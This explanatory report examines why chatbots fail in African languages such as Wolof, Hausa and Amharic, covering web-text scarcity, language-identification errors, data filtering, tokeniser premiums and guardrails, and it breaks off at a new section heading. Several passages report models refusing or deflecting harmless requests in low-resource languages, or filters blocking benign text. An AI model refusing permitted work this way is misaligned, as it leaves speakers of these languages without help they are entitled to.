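# Why language models fail for underrepresented languages and regions: training data, guardrails, and how to tell them apart

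## How a chatbot is built and where languages get left out

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of text to produce more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models and work best in English. Their answers get less accurate, stranger or more one-sided in many African and other non-Western languages, and on questions about the places where people speak them. People usually suspect either that the model had too little text to learn from or that the developer restricted it on purpose, but it is often hard to tell which from the reply alone.

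Suppose a groundnut farmer near Kaolack, in Senegal, finds brown spots on the leaves and asks a chatbot, in Wolof, whether a neighbour's leftover pesticide will help and how much to use. The chatbot might answer in fluent Wolof but give the wrong dose. It might also reply in French, produce a jumble of half-words, or politely decline to help.

Each of these replies could have several causes. The wrong dose could come from a model that learned Wolof grammar from a small amount of text with hardly any agronomy in it, or from a model that learned plenty of agronomy but has no facts about this particular plot. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), which draws on work with agronomists in Kenya and India, reports that even writing test questions with one right answer was difficult, because so much depends on the previous crop, the fertiliser already in the soil and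 what the farmer can afford. A reply in French could mean that the model's Wolof is too weak to write in, that language-detection software mistook the question for French (urban Wolof borrows heavily from it), or that the company limited the chatbot to a fixed list of languages. Garbled text could come from a shortage of training data, or from crude compression of the model to fit a cheap computer. The refusal may be a rule about pesticides working as intended, a filter wrongly flagging a harmless Wolof sentence, or a model declining to answer in a language it handles badly.

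*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these failures in a single study. The study put matched English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis to six models, five of them small enough to run on local hardware. In Hausa, one of the five mostly refused, one returned nothing to most questions, one answered many in Swahili (an unrelated language), and others gave confident advice that was wrong. On a scale from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one, the small models' average fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa. The sixth, a leading commercial model, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. The study is small, with 128 answers, but the gap between the small models and the large one is wide, and a second rater working blind found it too. It is therefore a little misleading to say that chatbots "can't do" a language,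 because the weakness belongs to a particular model in that language.

The wording of a reply is a poor guide to its cause. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) re-examined 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a safety test had scored as non-harmful. Only 40% were genuine refusals, in which the model rejected the task or offered a safe alternative. Another 51.5% were either unusable answers or language deflections, which decline by citing the language. Excluding bland, generic answers, which a model may give deliberately, lowers the 51.5% to 34.5%. An automated classifier sorted the answers, but it could not settle how to classify the bland ones, even with the categories spelled out.

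### Many speakers, little text

Wolof is a *low-resource language*. Here the term means a language with little digital text or few tools for training models, however many people speak it; a high-resource language has plenty of both. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers that study such languages and found that the label covered four different things: political and economic history, the people and devices available, the existing data and software, and how much say speakers have in what gets built. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) criticises, with some justification, the use of the term in papers even for Chinese, Arabic and Bengali.

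A language can have many speakers but little written text, as Wolof does in Senegal. More than 80% of the population speaks it as a first or second language, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026). But French is the official language and was for decades the only language of schooling and administration, so Senegal's laws, textbooks and reports, the kinds of text that fill the web elsewhere, are in French. Wolof has an official spelling, but few people learned it at school and few follow it. It also has two scripts, the Latin alphabet and an Arabic-based one called Ajami, which people use mainly for religious writing and traditional medicine. *Kallaama* (2024), which presents a collection of recorded speech about farming in Wolof and two other Senegalese languages, reports that articles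 on social networks are in French while the comments underneath are mostly in Wolof.

Researchers at the telecoms company Orange could gather only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof text to build their Wolof models, according to *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026). A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, and can be a word, part of a word or a single byte. The paper gives the number of Wolof speakers as 23 million, which works out to a little over half a token per speaker.

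### From collected text to finished product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides chatbot development into stages and notes that different developers sometimes carry them out. A chatbot's support for a language can suffer at each stage.

Developers begin by collecting text, most of it from the web. This leaves out whatever people say aloud but never type, which for Wolof includes a great deal of radio, market talk and advice between farmers. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that African languages together make up less than half a percent of the documents in one widely used multilingual web collection. The largest models train on more than a trillion tokens, so Orange's whole Wolof collection would be about one part in 77,000 of that training data.

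Developers then filter the text. They remove duplicates, spam and harmful material, and use software to sort pages by language. Text with irregular spelling, or with French mixed in, is easy to misfile or throw away. Azime and colleagues tested how well three well-known language models could identify the language of a text. The models were right 63% to 80% of the time for African languages and 94% to 98% of the time for those of western, northern and southern Europe. Developers normally use other programs for sorting, so these figures show how hard the task is more than how much text is actually lost. People also decide what to filter, but they usually do it to get clean data, so text lost by accident at this stage counts as missing text.

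A program called a tokeniser then cuts the remaining text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary by counting which strings of characters occur most often, so common English words stay whole while many Wolof words break into fragments. A sentence in Wolof therefore takes more tokens than the same sentence in English, costs more to process and gives the model less meaningful units to learn from. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025) counts 23 scripts in active use in Africa but found only three of them, Latin, Arabic and Ge'ez, in the models it reviewed.

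*Pretraining* is the first and largest training stage. The model learns to predict the next token in the collected text, and in the process it learns both the grammar of a language and facts the text contains. When the collection has little text in a language, the model learns less of both. Lecorvé and colleagues measured this in Qwen3, a family of freely downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, before any adaptation. On their scale, 0 is the score of random guessing and 1 is the maximum. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.52 for understanding English and 0.10 for understanding Wolof. For producing text, it scored 0.46 in English and 0.00 in Wolof. Commercial models from 2025 did much better, but a gap remained. GPT-5, for instance, scored 0.41 for understanding Wolof and 0.70 for understanding English.

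*Post-training* turns this predictor of text into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then train it on judgements about which of two answers is better, to teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Almost all of this material is in English or a few other large languages. Orange had to make most of its Wolof examples by machine translation, but they raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score for understanding Wolof from 0.07 to 0.33. For the preference judgements, Lecorvé and colleagues used a public set of 233,804 pairs, covering safety among other subjects, of which 98% were in English and none in Wolof. Their four safety tests were also in English, and they say that someone still needs to test the models for harmful behaviour in Wolof. It is therefore unknown whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests in Wolof, or refuses harmless ones.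 This reliance on English is common across the industry. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, states that safety training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages.

At deployment, a company builds a product around the model, as ChatGPT is built around GPT-5. The product adds a chat window, web access and usually some controls. These may include a standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation, and a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. The filter is often a *guard model*, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. A *guardrail* is anything a developer adds on purpose to restrict output, including these controls and refusal training. Guardrails may go untested in languages with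 little data.

A language may also never make the list of supported languages. Google has extended its AI search answers to 13 African languages, including Wolof, as Lifestyle and Tech reported in *Google brings AI Overviews and AI Mode to 13 African languages* (2026). According to the South African news site IT-Online, Google chose them based on current search activity, which presumably favours languages that people already search in. Many developers publish no clear list. Hussen and colleagues could not establish from the documentation which languages GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 or DeepSeek supported, so a user who got a strange answer in Wolof had no way to check whether the developer claimed to support the language.

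### Language and place are separate problems

The farmer could ask in French instead of Wolof. That would remove the language difficulty, but the question would still be difficult because it is about Senegal. Similarly, someone who asks in perfect English for Malawi's fertility rate may get a wrong figure.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) varied country and language separately to distinguish what a model lacks about a place from what it loses in a language. The study asked 100 questions about population and health statistics for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, each in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Averaged over eight models, accuracy in English was 49% to 50% for the United Kingdom and the United States and 20% for Nigeria. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy on the Nigerian questions by a further 9 points. Letting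 the models answer in English made almost no difference, which suggests that most of the missing facts were absent from the models altogether.

The result depends on the kind of fact tested. Official statistics are a hard test, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian items come from a single survey report, so a model that had learned the contents of that report would have scored far higher. When Afolabi and colleagues wrote English question sets for all 54 African countries, including Malawi, their strongest model scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics but 26% on statistics. Advice on pesticide doses in a particular district is probably more like the statistics, because it also depends on exact local figures that few web pages repeat.

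### Three causes, three remedies

A *coverage gap* occurs when training text in a language or about a place is too scarce or too poor for the model to handle that language or place well. A *deliberate guardrail* is a restriction that works as the developer intended. A *misfiring guardrail* misses harm or blocks harmless text because its makers had little data in the language. The farmer's "I can't help with that" could come from any of the three, and the cause determines who would need to act and what they would need to do.

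If the model was trained on too little Wolof, the remedy is more and better Wolof text. Azime and colleagues want governments to pay for language work and communities to collect and check material in their own languages, but the developer still has to train the model on it. More Wolof text won't remove a rule against giving out pesticide doses. Someone has to change that rule, and the company that wrote it, or a government that demanded it, is accountable for it.

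A misfiring guardrail is the easiest of the three to misdiagnose. The rule behind it may be sensible. The filter needs Wolof examples and testing by Wolof speakers, and whoever built it or deployed it in Senegal without checking it is responsible. Campaigning to loosen the rule would be a mistake if the filter is already letting dangerous Wolof requests through. Adding Wolof to the chatbot's own training might not help, since the filter is often a separate model.

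The causes can also occur together. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined 1.9 million responses in ten languages, considered weak language ability, bad translation and mismatched concepts as explanations, and concluded that several linked mechanisms were involved. One company also doesn't always control every stage of development. Orange built its Wolof models on Alibaba's Qwen3, trained them on examples translated by Google's software, and used preference judgements from a public dataset released by another group. If such a model refused a harmless question, the cause could be any of these components or a filter that Orange had added afterwards. For that reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test the model and the deployed product separately before deciding what to fix.

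## How much text exists in each language, and what is discarded before training

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a small non-profit has been building since the late 2000s. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compared each language's share of the archive's pages with its share of the world's speakers. English had 42% of the pages but 18% of the speakers. Chinese had 5.6% of the pages and 14.3% of the speakers, and Arabic had 0.7% and 4.1%. Common Crawl acknowledges the bias towards English and has asked speakers of other languages for help, because its staff speak only a few languages.

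Most African languages have a far smaller share than Arabic. Amharic has about 57 million speakers but makes up 0.0046% of pages, or roughly one in 22,000, in a Common Crawl crawl from 2026. The page share comes from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a machine-generated report that copies Common Crawl's official table.

Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. According to Common Crawl's statistics, 0.61% of the pages it collected in 2026 were on the national domains of African countries, such as Senegal's .sn, a slow rise from 0.48% in 2020. The Czech domain alone had 1.10%. Addresses ending in .com or .net make up 45% of the pages and can belong to sites from any country, so this count misses some African sites. A page on Kenya's domain may well be in English. Still, the figure suggests that the web has little text from African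 countries in any language, which matters for questions about those places as well as questions in their languages.

Wikipedia and the large cleaned-up collections have the same imbalance. Azime and colleagues counted 53 African languages among the 341 active Wikipedias in June 2025. Those 53 editions hold less than 5% of all articles, about as many as the German edition alone. African languages make up less than half a percent of documents in FineWeb2, a cleaned version of Common Crawl's non-English pages. Russian accounts for 13.3% of the collection and French for 7%. The amount of text also varies among African languages. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) reports that FineWeb2 has 3.3 billion tokens of Moroccan Arabic and 2.5 billion of Afrikaans, but only 1.1 billion of Swahili and 0.4 billion of Amharic.

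*AfrIFact* (2026) lists each language's number of speakers and amount of text in MADLAD-400, another large multilingual web collection. The last column below is the ratio of the two.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Text (megabytes) | Bytes per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 71–106 | 2,400 | 23–34 |
| Shona | 11 | 266 | 24 |
| Zulu | 27 | 257 | 10 |
| Amharic | 57 | 509 | 9 |
| Hausa | 77 | 630 | 8 |
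| Igbo | 31 | 251 | 8 |
| Yorùbá | 46 | 239 | 5 |

Five bytes per speaker is about one short word. Shona has a quarter as many speakers as Yorùbá but more text, so the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text. Research attention is also uneven. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of the field, found 25 papers on Nigerian Pidgin, which has 121 million speakers, and 204 on Amharic, which has fewer than half as many. It attributes the difference mainly to institutional support, available data and language policy.

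All these text counts depend on software that identifies the language of each page. For small languages the software is often wrong, so a count can be too high as easily as too low.

### How software sorts pages by language

FineWeb2 is a useful example because its makers, at the AI company Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL, published the whole procedure. They first blocked a list of adult sites and extracted the readable text from each remaining page (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *FineWeb2*, 2025). A simple classifier then gave each page a confidence score from 0 to 1 for being in English. Pages that scored at least 0.65 went into a separate English collection, which removed about 40% of all pages.

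The remaining pages went to a second classifier, GlotLID, which has about 1,880 labels. Like most programs of this kind, it identifies a language by its short sequences of characters, since some are common in one language and rare in others. Larger neural networks can also do this, but they are too slow and expensive to run on billions of pages. GlotLID returns the most likely language for each page with a confidence score, and pages that score below a threshold are discarded.

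Some older collections used one confidence threshold for every language. This penalises languages with a close relative, because the classifier has lower confidence when two languages are hard to tell apart. Penedo and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each language. They subtracted one standard deviation from the median confidence of all pages labelled as that language, and limited the result to between 0.3 and 0.9. The threshold for Slovak is 0.667.

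To choose this formula, they trained small test models on text that had passed different thresholds. Russian and Arabic did best with thresholds above 0.8. Swahili did best at around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili. The model did better without those pages, so many of them were presumably junk or in other languages. Some were probably real Swahili, perhaps slang or text mixed with English, but we can't tell from this experiment how many. Swahili was the only sub-Saharan language among the nine they tested.

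If a classifier has no label for a language, text in that language is either lost or filed under a related one, as Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026) explain in *AFROSCOPE*, a study of language identification in Africa. The continent has more than 2,000 languages. GlotLID's training data cover 523 of them, and those of AfroLID, a classifier made for African languages, cover 513. Kwon and colleagues combined sources to reach 640, which they believe is the widest coverage so far. About two-thirds of African languages have no label even in this system, though many of them probably have very little text online.

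Classifiers can also misidentify languages they have labels for. Kwon and colleagues found that classifiers repeatedly confuse Kinyarwanda with Kirundi, and Lamnso with Tikar, two languages of Cameroon. Confusion with English is also common. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to label web text in 109 languages and used a standard program to remove stray English lines. They had to switch it off for Nigerian Pidgin, Shona and Southern Sotho, among others, because it mistook too many lines in those languages for English. FineWeb2 uses a different English detector, but any page it mistook for English would have gone into the English collection before GlotLID examined it.

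Mixed pages are another problem, because each page gets a single label. A Senegalese news article in French with a hundred Wolof comments would probably count as French. If the page were labeled Wolof instead, the French article would go into the Wolof collection.

#### Why small errors swamp small languages

Wrongly labelled pages do the most damage in the smallest languages, where they can outnumber the genuine pages. In tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GlotLID's false-positive rate, meaning the share of text in other languages that wrongly gets a particular label, averaged 0.006% across 1,351 languages. At that rate, GlotLID would wrongly assign about 60,000 pages from a billion-page crawl to a small language. If the crawl contained only 10,000 genuine pages in that language, six-sevenths of the resulting collection would be in the wrong language, even if GlotLID found every genuine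 page. The same 60,000 pages would hardly matter in a German collection of tens of millions.

This is only an illustration, because real mistakes are not spread evenly and thresholds remove some of them. Results could be much worse than average for a language with a large, closely related neighbour, and much better for one with a distinctive script.

The classifiers' overall scores depend heavily on the test. The usual measure, the F1 score, combines the share of pages given a language label that are actually in that language with the share of pages in that language that get the label. A perfect score is 100. On the volunteers' web text, most of the eight classifiers that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested scored in the 60s, even counting only the languages they are supposed to cover. Earlier tests had produced higher scores, partly because they used clean text or text much like the classifiers'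 training data.

However, Kwon and colleagues found that GlotLID scored 94 on just the 25 African languages in the same test set. About 7% of the test sentences in these languages overlapped with its training data, which may have helped a little. More importantly, these languages have enough web text for volunteers to label. GlotLID scored 74 on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 117 African languages. Language identification therefore seems to work well for the best-documented African languages but poorly for many of the others.

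It is hard to measure how poorly the existing classifiers perform. The volunteers could only label pages that these classifiers had picked out as likely to be in their language, because searching random web pages would have taken too long. Some volunteers ran out of pages to label. If the classifiers miss a language, few of its pages end up in the test meant to detect that error.

General-purpose language models don't solve this. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 67 at identifying African languages, while GlotLID, a dedicated language identification model, scored 91. In a broader test by Kwon and colleagues, which covered 640 African languages, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47 and GlotLID scored 69.

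### What the surviving text is like

Even correctly labelled text can be unrepresentative of how a language is normally used. In many small languages the easiest text to find is a translation of the Bible, which affects both the collections and the classifiers. Kwon and colleagues found that Bible translations make up 73% of the African-language sentences in GlotLID's training data and 95% of those in AfroLID's. A classifier trained mostly on scripture is more likely to recognise a sermon than a post about football. Penedo and colleagues inspected their own results in more than 500 languages and found that many collections were almost entirely Bible text, Wikipedia or both.

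A model could learn a good deal of grammar from such a collection, but very little about spots on groundnut leaves.

Small Wikipedia editions have quality problems too. In September 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. These estimates are informal, but if they are even roughly right, models learn these languages partly from the output of earlier translation software, including its mistakes.

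Researchers have known for years that multilingual collections contain bad text. In the best-known early audit, published in 2022, Kreutzer and colleagues checked 205 single-language collections by hand and found at least 15 with no usable text. Collections have improved since then, but the totals alone still reveal some problems. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026), which describes a set of South Slavic web collections, notes that some multilingual datasets contain far more Bosnian than Serbian, even though Serbian has more speakers. The two languages are very similar, so a likely explanation is that software mislabeled Serbian pages as Bosnian.

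A recent audit of Slovak shows how much can get through modern filters. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, gave an AI agent read-only access to the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 and told it to look for systematic faults, without saying what kind. A native speaker then labelled samples of what it found, without knowing where each document came from. The largest fault was a network of machine-generated pages, which made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words, and 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from 2023. The agent also found pornographic spam and Czech text labelled as Slovak. FineWeb2 has a word-list filter against text from related languages, but it applies only where measured contamination was above 10%, and Slovak was below that.

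The samples were small. The Slovak speaker judged 74% of 19 documents from the machine-generated network to be defective, compared with 8% of 25 documents chosen at random. The agent also wrongly reported one group of sites as machine-translated junk, when the speaker found a defect in only one of 14 documents. The speaker's check showed that text an agent flags as machine-translated can still be usable.

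Each run of the agent cost less than three dollars, so the same check would be affordable for Hausa or Wolof. Finding speakers to label the samples, and then getting a developer to act on the results, would be harder. Slovak has only five million speakers, far fewer than Hausa, but it has decades of digital publishing and its own research groups. There is no reason to expect cleaner data in languages without these. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a paper on another multilingual collection, notes that extracting text and identifying its language are often harder for lower-resource languages, and calls a full assessment of quality across hundreds of languages impossible.

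A newer uncertainty is how much web text was written by AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how many pages in Common Crawl contain AI-written text, up to August 2026. But its detector performs unevenly across languages, and outside English it was calibrated in only some languages, using the output of models from around 2023. The paper therefore gives no reliable figure for any single language other than English, and the share of new web text written by AI in Yorùbá or Wolof is unknown.

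### Filters that developers choose

The losses described so far are mostly accidental, but developers also remove text on purpose. They delete near-duplicates and pages that break simple rules, such as those on how often words repeat or how many lines end in punctuation. Many then use a classifier to keep text that looks informative and remove text that looks toxic.

In Penedo and colleagues' experiments, each main step of the cleaning improved the average score of models trained on the resulting text. But a rule written for English can fail in other languages. Some languages don't put spaces between words, so a rule about average word length makes no sense until software has split the text into words. Penedo and colleagues adjusted their rules using statistics from each language. Where a language had no word-splitting program, they used the one for its closest relative.

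The clearest measurements of whose text gets filtered out come from English. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a widely used English collection whose makers had discarded any page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The list removed 42% of the pages that were probably in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% in white-aligned English. An automatic classifier assigned the dialects, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

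*AboutMe*, a 2024 study by Lucy and colleagues, also examined geography. The researchers collected 10.3 million "about me" pages, extracted where the people or organisations described on them came from and what they did, and ran ten common filters over their websites. Some quality filters behaved more like topic filters, and some English-language detectors overlooked English pages from particular parts of the world. A farm supplier in northern Nigeria who advertises in English, the web's best-supported language, could still have a page discarded because of how people write English there. Both studies covered only English, and it is unclear how far their results apply to other languages.

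In low-resource languages, the more common problem may be that developers don't filter at all. *Apertus* (2025) describes an openly documented Swiss model trained on text in more than 1,800 languages. The developers applied quality and toxicity filters only to the 20 languages with the most text, because the amount drops quickly after that. They left text in the other languages unfiltered but used only part of it, so that the filtered languages would keep their natural share of the total. The smaller languages therefore lost text without the remainder being any cleaner, and the model could learn from any spam or abuse it contained.

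Filters like these are deliberate, as guardrails are, but for users and anyone trying to fix the problem, the result is a coverage gap. A guardrail may leave the knowledge in the model, whereas a training-data filter stops the model from acquiring it. Suppose a toxicity filter removed most Hausa pages about pesticide poisoning because the word for "poison" was on its list. The model would not refuse a question about pesticide poisoning but would more likely give a vague or wrong answer, and loosening the chatbot's rules would not help. A filter can also misfire for the same reason as a guardrail.

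### Why there was so little text to begin with

Better software could recover some lost pages, but not text that people never published. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shortage of African-language data largely to historical policies that favoured foreign languages. Colonial governments worked in English, French or Portuguese, and most governments kept these as languages of state after independence. In much of Africa, as in Senegal, the long, factual documents that institutions later put online are therefore in a European language.

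Languages that had state support tend to have more text. South African governments promoted Afrikaans in schools, universities and broadcasting for much of the twentieth century, and it now has more than twice as much text in FineWeb2 as Swahili. Amharic was long the language of government in Ethiopia. Hussen and colleagues found that it was one of only four African languages supported by all the older multilingual models they compared, which they credit to its larger digital collections and its inclusion in government and international datasets. But official status doesn't guarantee plentiful text. Amharic makes up only a tiny fraction of Common Crawl and has about as many bytes per speaker in MADLAD-400 as Hausa.

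Policy also affects spelling, because people who never learned to write their language at school spell it in their own ways. Hussen and colleagues note that even basic text processing becomes difficult without agreed spelling rules.

Web crawlers miss both speech and private messaging groups, where people do write in their own language. Transcribing recordings could recover some of the speech, and projects such as Kallaama, a collection of Senegalese speech about farming, have begun doing this. But speech recognition systems need transcribed examples in a language before they can transcribe more of it.

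Finally, getting online costs money. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2024 that 38% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 91% in Europe. People who pay for phone data by the megabyte are probably more likely to send messages, which crawlers can't read, than to run a website. Those who do publish often have a commercial reason to use French or English, which advertisers and readers abroad can understand. A Senegalese news site that switched to Wolof would add useful text to the next crawl but might well lose income.

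## How text is split into tokens, and why some languages fare worse

Before training a model, developers fix its vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write. Most do this with *byte-pair encoding*. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and byte-pair encoding starts with those 256 values as the vocabulary. A program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, joins them into a new token and adds it to the vocabulary. It repeats this, including the new token in the next count, until the vocabulary reaches a planned size. Many recent models have between 130,000 and 260,000 tokens.

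Suppose the sample contains only the English word "water", 1,000 times, and the Wolof word for water, *ndox*, ten times. The vocabulary has room for four merges. The letters w and a occur together 1,000 times, so the program might join those first and then add t, e and r one at a time. (Several pairs tie, but any order gives the same result.) After four merges, "water" is a single token and *ndox* is still split into n, d, o and x. A fifth merge would go to the Wolof word. In a real sample, thousands of English words, names and scraps of computer code come before *ndox*, and the vocabulary may fill up before the program reaches it.

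To measure how the mix of training text affects token counts, Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, trained small tokenisers on proceedings of the European Parliament and changed only the share of French. With no French in the sample, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English for the same sentences. When a quarter of the sample was French, it needed 1.17 times as many. Raising the share from 25% to 75% cut French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased English tokens by 3.8%. A modest share of French was therefore enough to close most of the gap, but French shares a lot of spelling with English, and Wolof might need a larger share.

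Text volume is only part of the explanation. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) built separate tokenisers for 97 languages, using the same amount of text and the same vocabulary size for each. The languages still differed widely in how many tokens they needed for the same sentences. One likely reason is that most tokenisers don't let a token span a space between words, so a language that spreads its meaning over many short words needs at least one token for each. The differences shrank when the researchers let tokens span spaces, or chose a suitable vocabulary size for each language.

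### What a token premium costs

The *token premium* of a language is the number of tokens needed to write a set of sentences in that language, divided by the number needed for the same sentences in English. In the example above, *ndox* has a premium of 4.

A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, including the conversation so far. This limit is called its context window. With a premium of 4, a window of 8,000 tokens holds only as much content as 2,000 tokens would in English, so the chatbot loses the beginning of a conversation much sooner. If the company charges per token, the same content costs four times as much, and a reply takes about four times as long to write. If a developer caps replies at 500 tokens, a reply is cut off at the point an English one would reach in 125 tokens, and a user who receives half an answer could easily suspect that a filter blocked the rest.

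In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others, and Ahia and colleagues linked such differences to what users pay. Pricing rules can make the gap in cost wider than the gap in tokens. Google doubles its input price for Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated a long working session that re-sends its whole history at every turn, and French crossed that threshold at turn 29 and English at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as an English one, although French needed only 1.41 times as many tokens.

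### Scripts and measured premiums

Some scripts start at a disadvantage because their characters take more bytes to store. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter. It uses three for an Ethiopic character, as in Amharic and Tigrinya, and four for a letter of Adlam, a script for the Fulani language of West Africa. The Amharic greeting ሰላም (*selam*) has three characters, so it takes nine bytes. A tokeniser with no merges for either script would split the greeting into nine tokens and a five-letter Adlam word into 20.

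*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) tested 11 tokenisers on translations of the same sentences in 19 African languages. Every tokeniser used more tokens per word for each of these languages than for English. The table gives some of the ratios to English.

| Language or script | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa (Latin) | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yorùbá (Latin) | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
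| Amharic (Ethiopic) | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

N'Ko is a script for Bambara and its close relatives in West Africa. Its letters take only two bytes each, fewer than Ethiopic characters, yet it has the highest ratio on most tokenisers. Bambara in Latin letters has a ratio of 1.98 on GPT-5's tokeniser. The ratio depends mostly on whether the vocabulary contains merges for a script, which developers can change. Somide attributes Gemma 4's low figure for Amharic to a large vocabulary that covers Ethiopic well. Qwen 3 has a much smaller vocabulary than Gemma 4, but its ratio for N'Ko is only 5.96.

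These ratios compare tokens per word, so they are not quite token premiums, which compare whole sentences. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, found a premium of 5.91 for Amharic on GPT-4o's tokeniser, which GPT-5 also uses. This is lower than the per-word ratio of 7.36, which implies that the Amharic translations have about a fifth fewer words than the English sentences. Somide calculates that a chatbot handling a million queries a month with GPT-5's tokeniser would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. With the whole-sentence premium, the Amharic estimate falls to about $1.1 million.

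Wolof seems to differ in the other direction. Its per-word ratio on GPT-5's tokeniser is 1.52, lower than the premium of 1.62 that Serval found on news sentences with the same tokeniser. The Wolof premium was between 1.64 and 1.79 on five other tokenisers, and roughly 2 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Improving the tokeniser of a finished model is harder. Churchill and Skiena gave a small Llama model new tokens for characters it had been splitting into several pieces, and estimated the new tokens' representations without retraining the model. In 12 low-resource languages, the model's internal state at the end of a sentence was often similar before and after the change. The method saves tokens, but it assumes the model has already learned something from text in the language. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen 3's tokeniser in a simple way, and the French premium fell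 only from 1.56 to 1.43.

Hussen and colleagues note that two older models, ByT5 and CANINE, avoid the problem of unfamiliar scripts by reading raw bytes or characters. A model that reads bytes can accept any script, but the premium remains. Arnett and colleagues cite premiums of 3.5 for Burmese and 3.9 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, when every byte is a token.

### Rare tokens and broken characters

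A tokeniser can contain *undertrained tokens*, which hardly ever appeared in the model's training data. This can happen because developers usually build the tokeniser first, from a sample of text, and may then train the model on a different collection. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and it can only learn useful numbers for tokens that appear in training. A prompt containing an undertrained token can make the model produce invented or garbled text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that got into the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

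Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched a range of open models for undertrained tokens by picking out tokens whose numerical representations looked untouched by training, then checking whether the model could repeat them when asked. The confirmed cases typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's tokeniser but was trained on different text, had 200 confirmed cases. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same text for the tokeniser and the model, had ten. A Hausa token could become undertrained in the same way if the tokeniser's sample had plenty of Hausa and the model's training text had little.

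Models can also fail on characters that have no token of their own. The model has to write such a character in pieces, sometimes byte by byte, and it picks each piece separately, with some randomness. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model, converted to work in single bytes, that wrote a geometric shape instead of a multiplication sign and a currency symbol instead of a superscript. In each case the first byte was right and a later one was wrong. In Ethiopic, the characters for *la* and *lu* differ only in their last byte, so the same error would change a vowel and look like a spelling mistake.

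Other slips produce bytes that don't form any character, so the screen shows a replacement sign, usually a question mark in a black diamond. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) proves that this can happen with any vocabulary that includes pieces of characters, and lists Llama 3 as a model with such a vocabulary. The risk is presumably greatest for rare characters. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) points out that a model may never have seen the right byte sequence for a very rare one.

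A software check can stop a model from writing invalid byte sequences, but it can't catch a wrong character that is validly encoded. The check can also cause errors. In *One Byte, One Token*, such a check clashed with a setting meant to speed up the model, and a reply in Chinese came out almost entirely as replacement characters. A reply full of these characters therefore points to a technical fault rather than a rule about content, though the fault may have nothing to do with training data. When a model has learned the answer but can't express it in the target language, the reply usually has no such visible clue.

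### Whether the premium explains worse answers

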